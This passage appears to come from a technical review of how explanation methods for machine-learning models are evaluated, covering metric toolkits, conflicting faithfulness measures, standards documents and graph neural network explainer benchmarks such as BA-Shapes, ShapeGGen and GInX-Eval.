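Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence is another name for plausibility. Completeness is different from the rule that SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output.

Most of the papers with quantitative tests measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three papers measured just one, often coherence, which cannot distinguish a faithful explanation from one that merely looks right. Nauta and colleagues recommend combining several tests to cover as many properties as possible.

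That would give a fuller picture, but it would not identify the best method. A complete explanation of a bank's network would include every weight, and making it compact would mean leaving nearly all of them out. Nauta and colleagues accept that these properties need balancing, but Co-12 does not fix how much each should count, so someone still has to choose between a more correct method and a more compact one.

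### What a toolkit does

An evaluation toolkit is a software library of ready-made tests. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presented one with more than 30 metrics. The metrics cover faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, whether the attribution falls on the right object, how concise the explanation is, the effect of randomising the network, and certain mathematical properties. The researchers counted two metrics each in Captum and AIX360, two well-known explanation libraries.

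A Quantus user supplies a trained model, some inputs and their attributions, then sets up a removal test with one line of code. In the published example, that line also sets removed pixels to black and makes the test ignore the sign of each attribution. Earlier removal tests showed that both settings can change how well a method scores.

Hedström and colleagues show how the choice of replacement for removed pixels affects the ranking of explanation methods. They built warnings and guidance into the software, and they write that no metric suits every task.

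*OpenXAI* (2022) goes further towards a common test by packaging datasets, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards. Its data include 5,000 artificial cases with 20 features and a known answer. Researchers can use it to compare their methods on the same cases, but they still have to choose which metric to rely on. A high rank on artificial data also does not show that a method will explain a particular bank's model correctly.

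*Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 17 toolkits with 86 metrics between them. Quantus covered the most Co-12 properties, six of the twelve, while eight toolkits covered only one. Five properties had no metric in any toolkit, including relevance to the user's needs. Le and colleagues point out that some of these may require trials with people. The survey dates from the end of 2022, so toolkits may have added metrics since.

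### The same metric in different toolkits

A metric called infidelity shows how much can depend on one setting. The tester alters an input and uses the attributions to predict how far the model's output will fall. To get the prediction, the tester multiplies each feature's attribution by the reduction in that feature and adds up the results. Then

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

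so lower is better. The bank's refused applicant has an income of 60 thousand dollars, and the model ignores income above 50. The gradient gives income an attribution of 0, and LIME with a wide neighbourhood gives it about 0.16. These are their errors for two possible alterations:

| Income reduced to | Actual fall in score | Gradient's squared error | LIME's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
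| 40 | 10 | 100 | 46.24 |

Both rows use the same formula and the same model, but the gradient scores better when the tester makes small alterations and LIME scores better when they are large.

Le and colleagues compared four implementations of infidelity, each with its default settings, on one picture of a handwritten digit. GradientSHAP in their table is a gradient-based approximation of SHAP:

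| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

The values differ by factors of thousands, which Le and colleagues attribute to different default alterations. All four implementations ranked the three methods in the same order, but the order can also change, as in the bank example. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values across toolkits and ask researchers to report the toolkit version and all settings.

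A toolkit therefore standardises the code, but researchers who run the same function can still reach different conclusions, because they can choose different data, alterations and metrics and report the combination that favours the method they prefer. Suppose two methods are equally good, and ten independent metrics each have an even chance of favouring either one. The chance that at least one metric favours a researcher's preferred method is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or more than 99.9%.

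### Whether metrics agree

The choice of metric matters partly because different metrics often lead to different conclusions. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods with 13 metrics on eight image datasets. For each method, they checked whether the images that scored well on one metric also scored well on another. Most of these correlations were weak, which suggests that the metrics measure different things.

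The metrics also favoured different methods, and no metric was best overall. On five of the six datasets with colour images, GradCAM and a version of SHAP that scores whole patches did better on some metrics, while methods that score individual pixels did better on others. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that the coarseness of the maps explains this.

Different versions of the same metric agreed more. When Gevaert and colleagues changed what replaced the removed pixels in the deletion test, the scores on ImageNet photographs had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. These correlations compare images within one method, so they don't contradict Picard and colleagues' finding that the fill-in greatly changed the ranking of methods. A new fill-in can leave the same images looking easy or hard to explain and still move one method ahead of another.

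Results did not carry over well between datasets either. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and DeepSHAP averages this over several reference images, which takes more computation. DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on most images of handwritten digits by nearly every metric.

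Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend that developers run a small pilot on their own data, keep the metrics that rank methods consistently across images, and drop redundant ones. This saves computation but does not show that the remaining metrics are valid, because a metric that always rewarded edge detection would also rank methods very consistently.

Later studies have found the same disagreement. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, two faithfulness metrics did not correlate with any of the others. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the LATEC benchmark, which covered 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, and in which conflicting metrics made rankings unreliable.

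### Why accurate measurements can conflict

Some of this disagreement comes from poor measurement, for example when distribution shift distorts a removal test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that better measurement would not remove all of it. They prove that any two of the metrics necessity, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

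A short film review, "good, not bad", is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose a model gives it a positive score of 0.90. One explanation marks "not" as the important word and another marks "good":

| Marked word | Score without it | Score from it alone | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| "good" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Higher scores are better in the last two columns, so "not" does better on necessity and "good" on sufficiency. Neither result is a mistake, because without "not" the word "bad" would make the review negative, while "good" is enough to make it positive.

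Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices in every metric of this kind: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Requiring an explanation to describe the model accurately doesn't settle any of them, so the justification has to come from the explanation's purpose. For example, someone who wants to know which word the verdict depended on has reason to prefer necessity, while someone who wants the shortest text that would produce the same verdict has reason to prefer sufficiency.

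### A framework for explanations of internal parts

Methods that look inside a network face the same difficulty. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal parts), complain that researchers often show selected successes and leave out simple baselines. Researchers also evaluate sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations and circuits by how well they reproduce behaviour, even though people may use both for the same purpose. The review proposes five dimensions on which to test them all:

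- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance scores match the measured effects of changing the parts. One measure is the correlation between the two.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for, such as the share of inputs on which changing them has a noticeable effect.
- **Stability:** whether the findings survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a reworded input.
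- **Causal validity:** whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether they affect it more than other behaviours.
- **Human interpretability:** whether people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors more successfully with the explanation than without it.

Barez and colleagues ask researchers to choose the model and behaviour first, set up baselines, apply the method with several seeds and settings, and report results on all five dimensions along with the failures. This would make weak results harder to hide and bring tests of usefulness into a field that relies heavily on computed scores.

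The framework still leaves much to the researcher's judgement. For example, its specificity score divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours that the researcher chooses. Suppose switching off a component changes the target by 0.6 and two controls by 0.3 and 0.1. The specificity is 0.6/1.0 = 0.60. If the researcher had left out the first control, the same component would score 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

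Even sufficiency has more than one formula. The review divides the circuit's performance by the full model's, while the MIB benchmark first subtracts from both the performance that remains when every part has been replaced. A circuit that scores 0.75 under MIB's formula can therefore score 0.67 under the review's.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones, that pass marks may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources in large studies. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

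### What official documents require

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TS 6254, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2025. It describes methods that organisations can use to meet different people's needs for explanations. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when work is still developing or when agreement on a full standard may come only later.

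In 2024 the IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, published IEEE 2894, a guide to the architecture of explainable AI systems. IEEE guides offer suggestions, not requirements. An earlier IEEE standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001 from 2021, comes closer to a test. It defines levels of transparency that an assessor can verify, for instance by checking whether users can ask a system to explain what it just did. A system can fail to reach a level, but the levels concern what kinds of explanation are available and don't set a minimum score for faithfulness.

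The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, and the people who receive those reasons should be able to understand them. The reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The third principle amounts to faithfulness, but NIST didn't set a score that a system must reach to satisfy it.

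Article 13 of the EU AI Act has more force than these documents because it is law. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to make those systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank that buys a scoring model. Article 13 does not name an explanation method, a metric or a threshold.

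Under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, the rules for credit scoring and other listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A bank should therefore check the current consolidated text for the date.

US lenders have a more specific duty to send applicants they refuse a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the regulations and their purpose both require these reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons, which compares fixed-length lists of features by the average of the features' Shapley-type scores. The legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices, but others had no clear justification.

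Haufe and colleagues similarly find that a preliminary standard from the German standards institute and guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union are too abstract to guide the use of explanations in a specific case. Several of these official documents set requirements that a company can fail to meet, but none includes a pass-or-fail test of an explanation method's faithfulness.

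### One standard or one for each purpose

Supporters of shared protocols want results that others can compare and check. Le and colleagues call for standard datasets and benchmarks, and Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability needs common tests before researchers can build on each other's findings. Without such standards, a paper's good result may depend more on the choice of test than on the method.

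Haufe and colleagues also want more discipline, but they would begin by defining what a correct explanation is for each purpose. All seven of them list Germany's national metrology institute among their affiliations, and the argument resembles a basic rule of measurement: one must define a quantity before judging an instrument that claims to measure it. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what information the users need.
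2. Turn that need into a formal problem with requirements.
3. Design a method to solve the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on suitable data with a known answer.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

They consider Quantus useful in the last step, but they do not accept removal tests as a measure of correctness in the earlier steps, because a suppressor variable can pass such a test.

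The bank's model shows why testers have to decide the purpose of an explanation first. Suppose the explanation for a refusal is "debt, not income". The applicant wants to know what to change, so a tester can count an explanation as correct if changing the feature it names could secure the loan. This explanation passes, because paying off debt could secure the loan and a higher income could not. An auditor may instead want to know which features the model uses for any applicant. The same explanation then fails, because income affects the score of everyone who earns less than $50,000. Averaging the two results would help neither the applicant nor the auditor.

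Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition of the purpose captures what the users meant, and they recommend that people from several professions agree on it. A precise question may also be unanswerable. For example, lenders rarely know enough about causes to advise applicants on how to become more likely to repay a loan, as opposed to how to get a higher score. Discovering this before choosing a method would still be better than giving applicants unfounded advice.

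Much of a protocol can still be the same for every purpose. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form on which anyone who introduces a metric would state what property it measures, what it assumes, when it fails and how a method could get a high score without being better. In their sample card for the deletion test, they warn that a method could do well by picking pixels whose removal makes the picture look unnatural. The form does not prescribe a metric. Evaluators could use Shanklin and colleagues' three choices in a similar way, answering the same questions for every metric according to its use. Hedström and colleagues also say that an evaluation must fit its application, data and users. Haufe and colleagues hope that validated procedures will eventually enter industry standards.

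A standard for a single use could satisfy both positions. They conflict only if a shared standard means one ranking of explanation methods for all uses, or if a good general score counts as proof of correctness. For loan refusals, a regulator could require lenders to test a fixed number of past cases, change the features named in each explanation by a specified amount, rerun the model and report how often the decision changed. Lenders could compare their results, and a method that kept recommending a higher income to applicants above the income ceiling would fail.

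## Graph models tested on planted patterns

Graph neural networks update each node of a graph by combining messages from its neighbours. Researchers who explain these networks had something close to a shared test from the start. They plant a small pattern, called a motif, in a random graph, train a network to detect it, and check whether an explainer marks the motif. Like known-answer tests on images, this test can go wrong when the network solves the task in a way the experimenter did not intend.

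### The original motif tests

A person can see whether a heatmap covers the dog in a photograph, but if an explainer marks six of the lines in an abstract graph of 700 dots, nobody can tell by looking whether it chose sensibly. Chemists can recognise groups of atoms in a molecule, but few other graphs are so easy for an expert to read. Graph researchers therefore had a strong reason to build test graphs for which they already knew the correct explanation.

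Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced both an explainer and the tests that later researchers adopted. The explainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and scales the messages along that edge accordingly. It then adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

−log P(original prediction | weighted graph) + size penalty

where P is the probability that the network assigns to its original prediction. The first term is small if the weighted graph still produces that prediction, and the penalty pushes the weights of unneeded edges towards zero. Dropping the edges with low weights leaves a small piece of the graph, which is the explanation.

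Their best-known test dataset, BA-Shapes, starts with a random graph of 300 nodes. The researchers attached 80 "houses" to it and added some random edges as noise. A house is a square with a triangle on top, with six edges and five nodes (one at the top, two in the middle and two at the bottom). The network must classify each of the 700 nodes as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. When it classifies a node as part of a house, the known correct explanation is that house. BA-Community joins two such graphs, Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a branching tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids to the same kind of tree.

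GNNExplainer beat a gradient method and the attention weights of a separately trained network by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. It had an advantage because the researchers set the maximum size of its explanations to the size of the motif, which a user with a real graph would not know.

Ying and colleagues also tried the explainer on 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They judged these explanations by eye and reported that the explainer correctly found carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists know to be mutagenic. This agreement with chemistry makes the explanations plausible, but nobody had established that the network relied on those groups.

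Researchers tested later explainers, including PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX, on the same artificial datasets or close variants (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). The practice has continued, and Tortorella (2025) describes the usual evaluation as a pipeline that begins with choosing or generating datasets with annotated answers.

### Overlap scores

There are several ways to score an explanation's overlap with a motif. Ying and colleagues treated the explainer's edge weights as predictions of which edges belong to the motif. Researchers often summarise such predictions by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the motif.

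That number can be high for a useless explanation, because most edges are outside the motif. Suppose a network's prediction can depend on 6 motif edges and 600 others. An explainer that ranks 12 wrong edges first and the 6 motif edges next scores 1 − 12/600 = 0.98, even though none of its top six edges are in the motif.

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured how much this matters for GNNExplainer. They compared the ROC area with the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges really belong to the motif. They also recorded what share of the motif's edges the explainer found when it could return 6 edges or 20:

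| Node explained | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Share found with 6 edges | Share found with 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Middle of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Part of a ring | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

With the correct size of six edges, GNNExplainer found about half to two thirds of a house. Judged by ROC areas alone, it would seem to find houses almost perfectly.

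The Jaccard index avoids the problem of the many irrelevant edges. It is the number of nodes or edges in both the explanation and the known answer, divided by the number in at least one of them. An exact match scores 1, and missing or extra parts lower the score. However, researchers must first decide how many parts the explainer may return.

### Why a network may not use the motif

A better overlap score does not help if the known answer is wrong for the network. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argued that this happens easily with the existing motif datasets. Chaszczewicz summarises their objections as four faults.

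One fault is that a network may treat one answer as the default. If every graph contains either motif A or motif B, a network can learn to detect only B and to answer "A" whenever it finds no B. An explainer that fails to highlight motif A is then correct, because the network doesn't use it. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a graph network made of decision trees, so that people can read what it learned. When trained to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a ring, the network learned to detect only houses and treated rings as "not houses".

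A network can also use only part of the evidence if that part is enough for the right answer. On Tree-Cycles, DT+GNN identified ring nodes by checking whether their neighbours had exactly two connections. Most nodes in the ring have two connections, while most nodes in a branching tree have one or three, so the network didn't need to trace the whole ring. The known answer for this dataset is still all six nodes in the ring.

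The third fault is that a trivial rule may find the motif without using the network. In BA-Shapes, a middle node touches the top node, the other middle node and one bottom node. If that middle node has no connections outside the house, a rule that marks a node and everything it touches will mark four of the five house nodes. Faber and colleagues mention simple rules such as nearest neighbours and PageRank, which measures how easily a random walk reaches each node. Chaszczewicz cites a later comparison in which such rules almost always beat the specialised explainers on the original datasets.

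Finally, the network may be bad at the task, or its design may force it to use parts of the graph outside the motif. In either case, a low overlap score could result from the network rather than the explainer.

### A square instead of a house

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested whether a trained network needed the whole house to make correct predictions. They gave a three-layer network only part of a node's surroundings and recorded its prediction and uncertainty. For middle nodes, the house alone produced the right answer in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone, with similarly low uncertainty. For top nodes, the house barely helped. The network's uncertainty was 1.21 given the house and 1.25 given only the top node itself.

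Suppose, then, that a network uses only the square to recognise a middle node. These are the Jaccard scores by node for three explanations:

| Explanation | Score against the house | Score against the square |
|---|---|---|
| The square | 4/5 | 1 |
| The whole house | 1 | 4/5 |
| The node and everything it touches | 4/5 | 3/5 |

Explanations are usually scored against the whole house. The explainer that correctly reports the square then loses a fifth of its score, while the one that wrongly includes the top node gets full marks. The trivial rule in the last row ties with the correct explanation, even though it would give the same result for any network. If explanations are scored against the square instead, the correct one ranks first and the trivial rule ranks last.

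Researchers who compare explainers by how well their output overlaps with the house will therefore favour those that return complete shapes, whether or not the network used the complete shape. Small differences between published scores are especially hard to interpret, because a better explainer could score lower.

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose a "motif search" to correct the answer key. For each kind of node, the experimenter gives the trained network several candidate patterns, such as the house, the square and the triangle. The pattern with the best accuracy and lowest uncertainty becomes the known answer, which therefore depends on the particular network, as it should.

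But the search doesn't prove that the network uses the winning pattern in the full graph. If the square and the triangle are each enough, the network may use both. A bare square is also unlike anything in the training data, so distribution shift can affect the result. The search is also somewhat circular as a test of GNNExplainer, which uses nearly the same criterion when it looks for a small piece of the graph that keeps the network confident. An answer key made this way could favour GNNExplainer over methods that define importance differently.

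An experimenter who controls the data could instead add separate squares and triangles to the graph and label their nodes "outside any house". Neither shape alone would then be enough to identify a house, so the network would need to use more of the house to label the added nodes correctly.

Himmelhuber and colleagues also recommend checking that the network still makes the same prediction from the final explanation. On BA-Shapes, the prediction changed for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18% of PGExplainer's. For the tops of houses, GNNExplainer's rate was 66%. CF-GNNExplainer's rate was 39%, which is less surprising because it looks for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, and the edges it finds need not be enough to produce the prediction by themselves.

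### New datasets and generators

Faber and colleagues still preferred artificial data with known answers, so they designed three new datasets to avoid the four faults. They named the experiments "infection", "community" and "saturation" in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The graph library PyTorch Geometric includes a task of the first kind, *torch_geometric.datasets.InfectionDataset*, but credits it to a different paper. Some nodes are infected, and the network must predict how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one. The natural answer for an explanation method to find is the shortest path between the two. This is harder to shortcut than a house, because a network cannot work out the path's length from only part of it. If two infected nodes are equally close, though, there are again two sufficient answers.

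According to Chaszczewicz, the two explainers designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, did badly on the three new datasets. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three datasets. In the 2019 results, by contrast, GNNExplainer easily beat a gradient method.

*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, starts with nodes that a network misclassifies, adds extra edges called decoys, and retrains the network. It tests explainers only on the nodes that the network now classifies correctly, taking the corrected predictions as evidence that the network used the decoys. It then measures what share of the explanation consists of decoys and what share of the decoys the explanation contains. With 10 decoys and an explanation of 8 edges, 6 of them decoys, these shares are 6/8 = 0.75 and 6/10 = 0.60. A corrected prediction is better evidence than planting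 a motif and assuming that the network uses it, but it doesn't show that every decoy mattered, since two or three might have been enough to change the prediction.

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more flexible generator, ShapeGGen, and a library of datasets and metrics, GraphXAI. ShapeGGen joins many small random graphs, each built around a motif, so that every node has at least one motif next to it. The neural network must count the motifs next to each node. In the standard version, the motif is a house, the count is one or two, and the graph has over 10,000 nodes.

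ShapeGGen lets the user change the motif, the size of the graph and how similar connected nodes are. Each node also has features, for example 11 numbers, of which 4 are related to the label and the rest are noise. ShapeGGen supplies separate answer keys for nodes, edges and features.

Agarwal and colleagues designed these conditions to rule out redundant evidence, weak networks and trivially correct explanations. Some of the old problems can still occur:

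- A network that must choose between "one" and "two" could treat "one" as the default and look only for signs of a second house.
- It could count houses by their squares.
- It could get some of its answers from the informative features and pay less attention to the houses.
- The node key marks every motif node within the network's reach, which is three steps in the standard version, although only motifs next to the explained node affect the label. A correct explanation could lose marks for leaving out a house two steps away.

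GraphXAI also allows several correct answers for one prediction and scores an explanation against the one it matches best. In the mutation data, for example, a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group counts as a valid reason. An explainer therefore loses no marks for reporting only one of two sufficient reasons. But if the key for BA-Shapes accepted either the square or the triangle, an explainer that reported the triangle would get full marks even on a network that used only the square.

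### What ShapeGGen found

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers against random explanations. Each explainer returned the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. SubgraphX, which searches for an important piece of the graph, did best on average on the ShapeGGen data. Its explanations were about 146% more accurate by the Jaccard index than those of the other methods. GradCAM came second on accuracy, and no explainer did well on every measure.

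Several other results depended on the kind of graph. The researchers measured unfaithfulness with a form of sufficiency score. Explanations were about 60% less unfaithful when the planted motif was a triangle than when it was a house. They were also about 56% more faithful when connected nodes tended to have similar rather than different features. Tests that use only one small motif in one type of graph can therefore make explainers look better than they are.

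The results for node features were worse. The best method, the plain gradient, beat random scores by only 0.001 on faithfulness. Most explainers also failed to reveal that a network's predictions depended on a protected feature, an artificial stand-in for an attribute such as race or gender. When the researchers changed that feature, the explanations stayed much the same.

SubgraphX did best on artificial graphs, but not on real molecules. Chaszczewicz notes that gradient-based methods outperformed it on GraphXAI's three real-world datasets, which the researchers had modified so that each prediction had a unique explanation.

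*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) addresses this gap with a benchmark of chemistry tasks. It criticises artificial datasets for lacking real-world complexity, and real ones, such as the mutation data, for being small and limited to a few tasks. It also objects that many evaluations depend on a threshold for deciding which parts count as important. Chemistry is a good source of known answers because a label can follow directly from a molecule's structure. If the label records whether a molecule contains a certain group of atoms, those atoms are the reason for a positive label. The reason for a negative label is that the group is absent, so there are no atoms to mark.

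Real molecules make the graphs more realistic, but a network can still learn a shortcut. If the chosen group nearly always occurs next to a nitrogen atom, a network could detect the nitrogen instead and get nearly every label right.

### Checking the answers against the network

Tai, Liu and colleagues argued in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (May 2026) that annotated answers are still the best available standard, as long as someone has checked that they fit the network. They studied networks that produce their own explanations by scoring the edges and then basing their prediction on the scored graph.

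They argue mainly that the alternative, checking whether the prediction survives when only the explanation remains, rewards explanations that leave almost nothing out. One of their networks changed its prediction on only 0.37% of molecules in this test, but its explanations kept about 89% of the total edge weight, so a user could learn very little from them about which parts mattered. Comparing the scores with annotated answers shows whether the important edges rank above the rest.

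Tai and colleagues had a reason to prefer this measure, since their own method did better on it. The method cleans up explanations by feeding each one back into the network and lowering the score of any edge whose importance changes. It improved agreement with the annotations in all 16 combinations of network type and dataset, while its results on the survival test were mixed. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that removing edges can count against their method in that test. Their example of the network that keeps nearly everything is still a fair objection to the survival test.

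They also describe agreement with annotations as a measure of plausibility. Such agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the annotated parts. Tai and colleagues state that earlier work, *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), verified this reliance for all four of their datasets, but they do not describe the procedure.

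An adequate check has to establish several things about the trained network:

1. It predicts accurately on new graphs, so that it has learned the task.
2. It makes the same prediction when it receives only the annotated part.
3. Its prediction changes when the annotated part is missing, which would reveal a default answer.
4. No smaller piece of the annotated part is enough.

A network that recognises middle nodes by the square would pass the first three steps and fail the fourth. Himmelhuber and colleagues' motif search covers the second and fourth steps. An experimenter who skips those two steps can't distinguish an explainer that finds what the network uses from one that tends to return complete houses regardless.

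Each new network also needs its own check. The 2025 paper reports that self-explaining networks trained with different random seeds give inconsistent explanations, and attributes the inconsistency to redundant edges. If one network uses the square and a retrained one uses the triangle, a key that passed the check for the first would be wrong for the second.

Most of these steps require cutting pieces out of a graph, so distribution shift can affect them too.

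## Graph models tested by deleting edges

A tester can also evaluate an explainer without planting a motif, by deleting the edges the explainer marked, rerunning the neural network and recording how its output changes. This works on real molecules or payment networks, for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

The necessity and sufficiency scores used for images and text apply unchanged to graphs. Suppose a network predicts that a molecule has a 0.90 probability of causing mutations. If deleting the marked bonds lowers this to 0.30, the necessity score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If keeping only the marked bonds gives 0.80, the sufficiency score is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10.

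Some researchers count changed predictions instead of measuring probabilities. If there are two classes and deleting the marked part lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the necessity score is 0.40 when measured by probability. It is 0 when measured by changed predictions, because the network still predicts the same class.

### Conflicting names

Papers on graphs usually call these scores "fidelity plus" and "fidelity minus", but they don't all assign the names the same way. In *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), fidelity plus is the necessity score. Most recent papers follow this usage, including *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026). In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), fidelity plus instead measures how quickly the prediction recovers when the tester starts with an empty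 input and adds the highest-scoring parts. *QGShap* (2025) also uses fidelity plus for a test that keeps only the top-ranked nodes.

In most papers, a low fidelity minus means that the marked part is enough by itself, but in *QGShap* it means that the prediction changes a lot without that part. Readers can't tell from the scores which meaning applies, because a high fidelity plus and a low fidelity minus are good under either convention. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) avoids the problem by using the names "sufficiency" and "necessity".

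### Why edges are hard to remove

A tester can paint a pixel grey, but an edge has no equivalent neutral value because it is either present or absent. Some researchers use soft deletion, which sets an edge's weight to zero and leaves the rest of the graph in place. Others use hard deletion, which removes the edges and any nodes that go with them. Hard deletion can break the graph into fragments that cannot exchange messages, and a molecule with missing bonds may be chemically impossible.

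Distribution shift is therefore a serious problem for graphs. Tai and colleagues consider it particularly severe for the necessity score of self-explaining networks, because these networks never train on graphs with the explanation removed.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) fed a network only the fragments that make certain molecules in the mutation data toxic. The network's internal representations of the fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. An explainer that correctly found these fragments would therefore get a poor sufficiency score.

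They also scored three artificial explanations: the known answer, random edge scores, and an inverted answer that ranks the known edges last. On graphs made from handwritten digits, the inverted answer got the best sufficiency score. On BA-2Motifs, where every graph contains either a house or a ring, random scores did best. Switching between soft and hard deletion also changed the top three in the ranking of real explainers on five of the six datasets.

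These results don't prove that the sufficiency score is wrong, because the networks may not use the known answers. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this possibility from distribution shift. But a researcher who has only the sufficiency score can't distinguish the two either.

### Retraining on damaged graphs

*GInX-Eval* adapts the remove-and-retrain test for images to graphs. The tester deletes the top 10% of edges from every training and test graph, trains the existing network further on the damaged training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test graphs. The tester then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. The score at each level is

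GInX = 1 − test accuracy

so a higher score means that the deleted edges contained more information the network needed. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy lost early, which rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first.

Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on graphs that contain either houses or grids. Without further training, accuracy fell whether they deleted edges according to the known answer, the random scores or the inverted answer. With further training, accuracy fell sharply once they deleted the top 10% of edges in the known answer, but it did not fall when they deleted edges according to the inverted answer. On this dataset, retraining removed the false signal caused by distribution shift.

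The researchers then tested a dozen explainers on six datasets. They concluded that GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which hides parts one at a time), RCExplainer and PGExplainer were no better than random. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did better than the gradient methods, but this order reversed under the sufficiency score.

However, random scores did about as well as the known answer on every dataset that had one, except Benzene. On those datasets, even a perfect explainer could hardly beat random scores, so failing to beat them is weak evidence against an explainer. Amara and colleagues suggest that breaking a few edges of a motif may be enough to destroy the information in it. The test also has little to measure on some real data, such as the mutation data, where the network was still about 85% accurate after a random half of the edges were deleted and it was trained further.

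As with images, retraining measures whether a new version of the network can predict well from the remaining edges, but the original network may have used different ones. Amara and colleagues recommend *GInX-Eval* for checking answer keys and new metrics, but consider it to require too much computation for routine use.

### Deleting a few edges at a time

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) instead keeps the original network and limits how many edges are deleted at once. To measure necessity, the tester deletes a set share of the marked edges, chosen at random, reruns the network and repeats this many times. If 10 edges are marked and the share is 0.3, each run deletes 3 of them. To measure sufficiency, the tester does the same with the unmarked edges. A share of 1 deletes all the edges being tested and gives the ordinary scores.

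Zheng, Shirani and colleagues check the new scores by starting from the known answer and making it worse step by step, adding wrong edges and removing right ones (*Robust fidelity*, the project's web page). In the 2024 conference version of the paper, they report that the new scores agree better with gold-standard measures than the old ones, on both artificial and real data. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) also object to feeding a network the explanation alone, and propose a measure based on how robust the prediction is (*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*).

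Zheng and colleagues later pointed out two remaining weaknesses. A network's predictions may become unreliable even when only a few edges are missing, and deleting a fixed share of a large explanation still removes a large part of the graph. Their F-Fidelity method addresses both problems by testing a copy of the network trained on graphs with randomly deleted edges, and by never deleting more of a graph than was deleted during that training.

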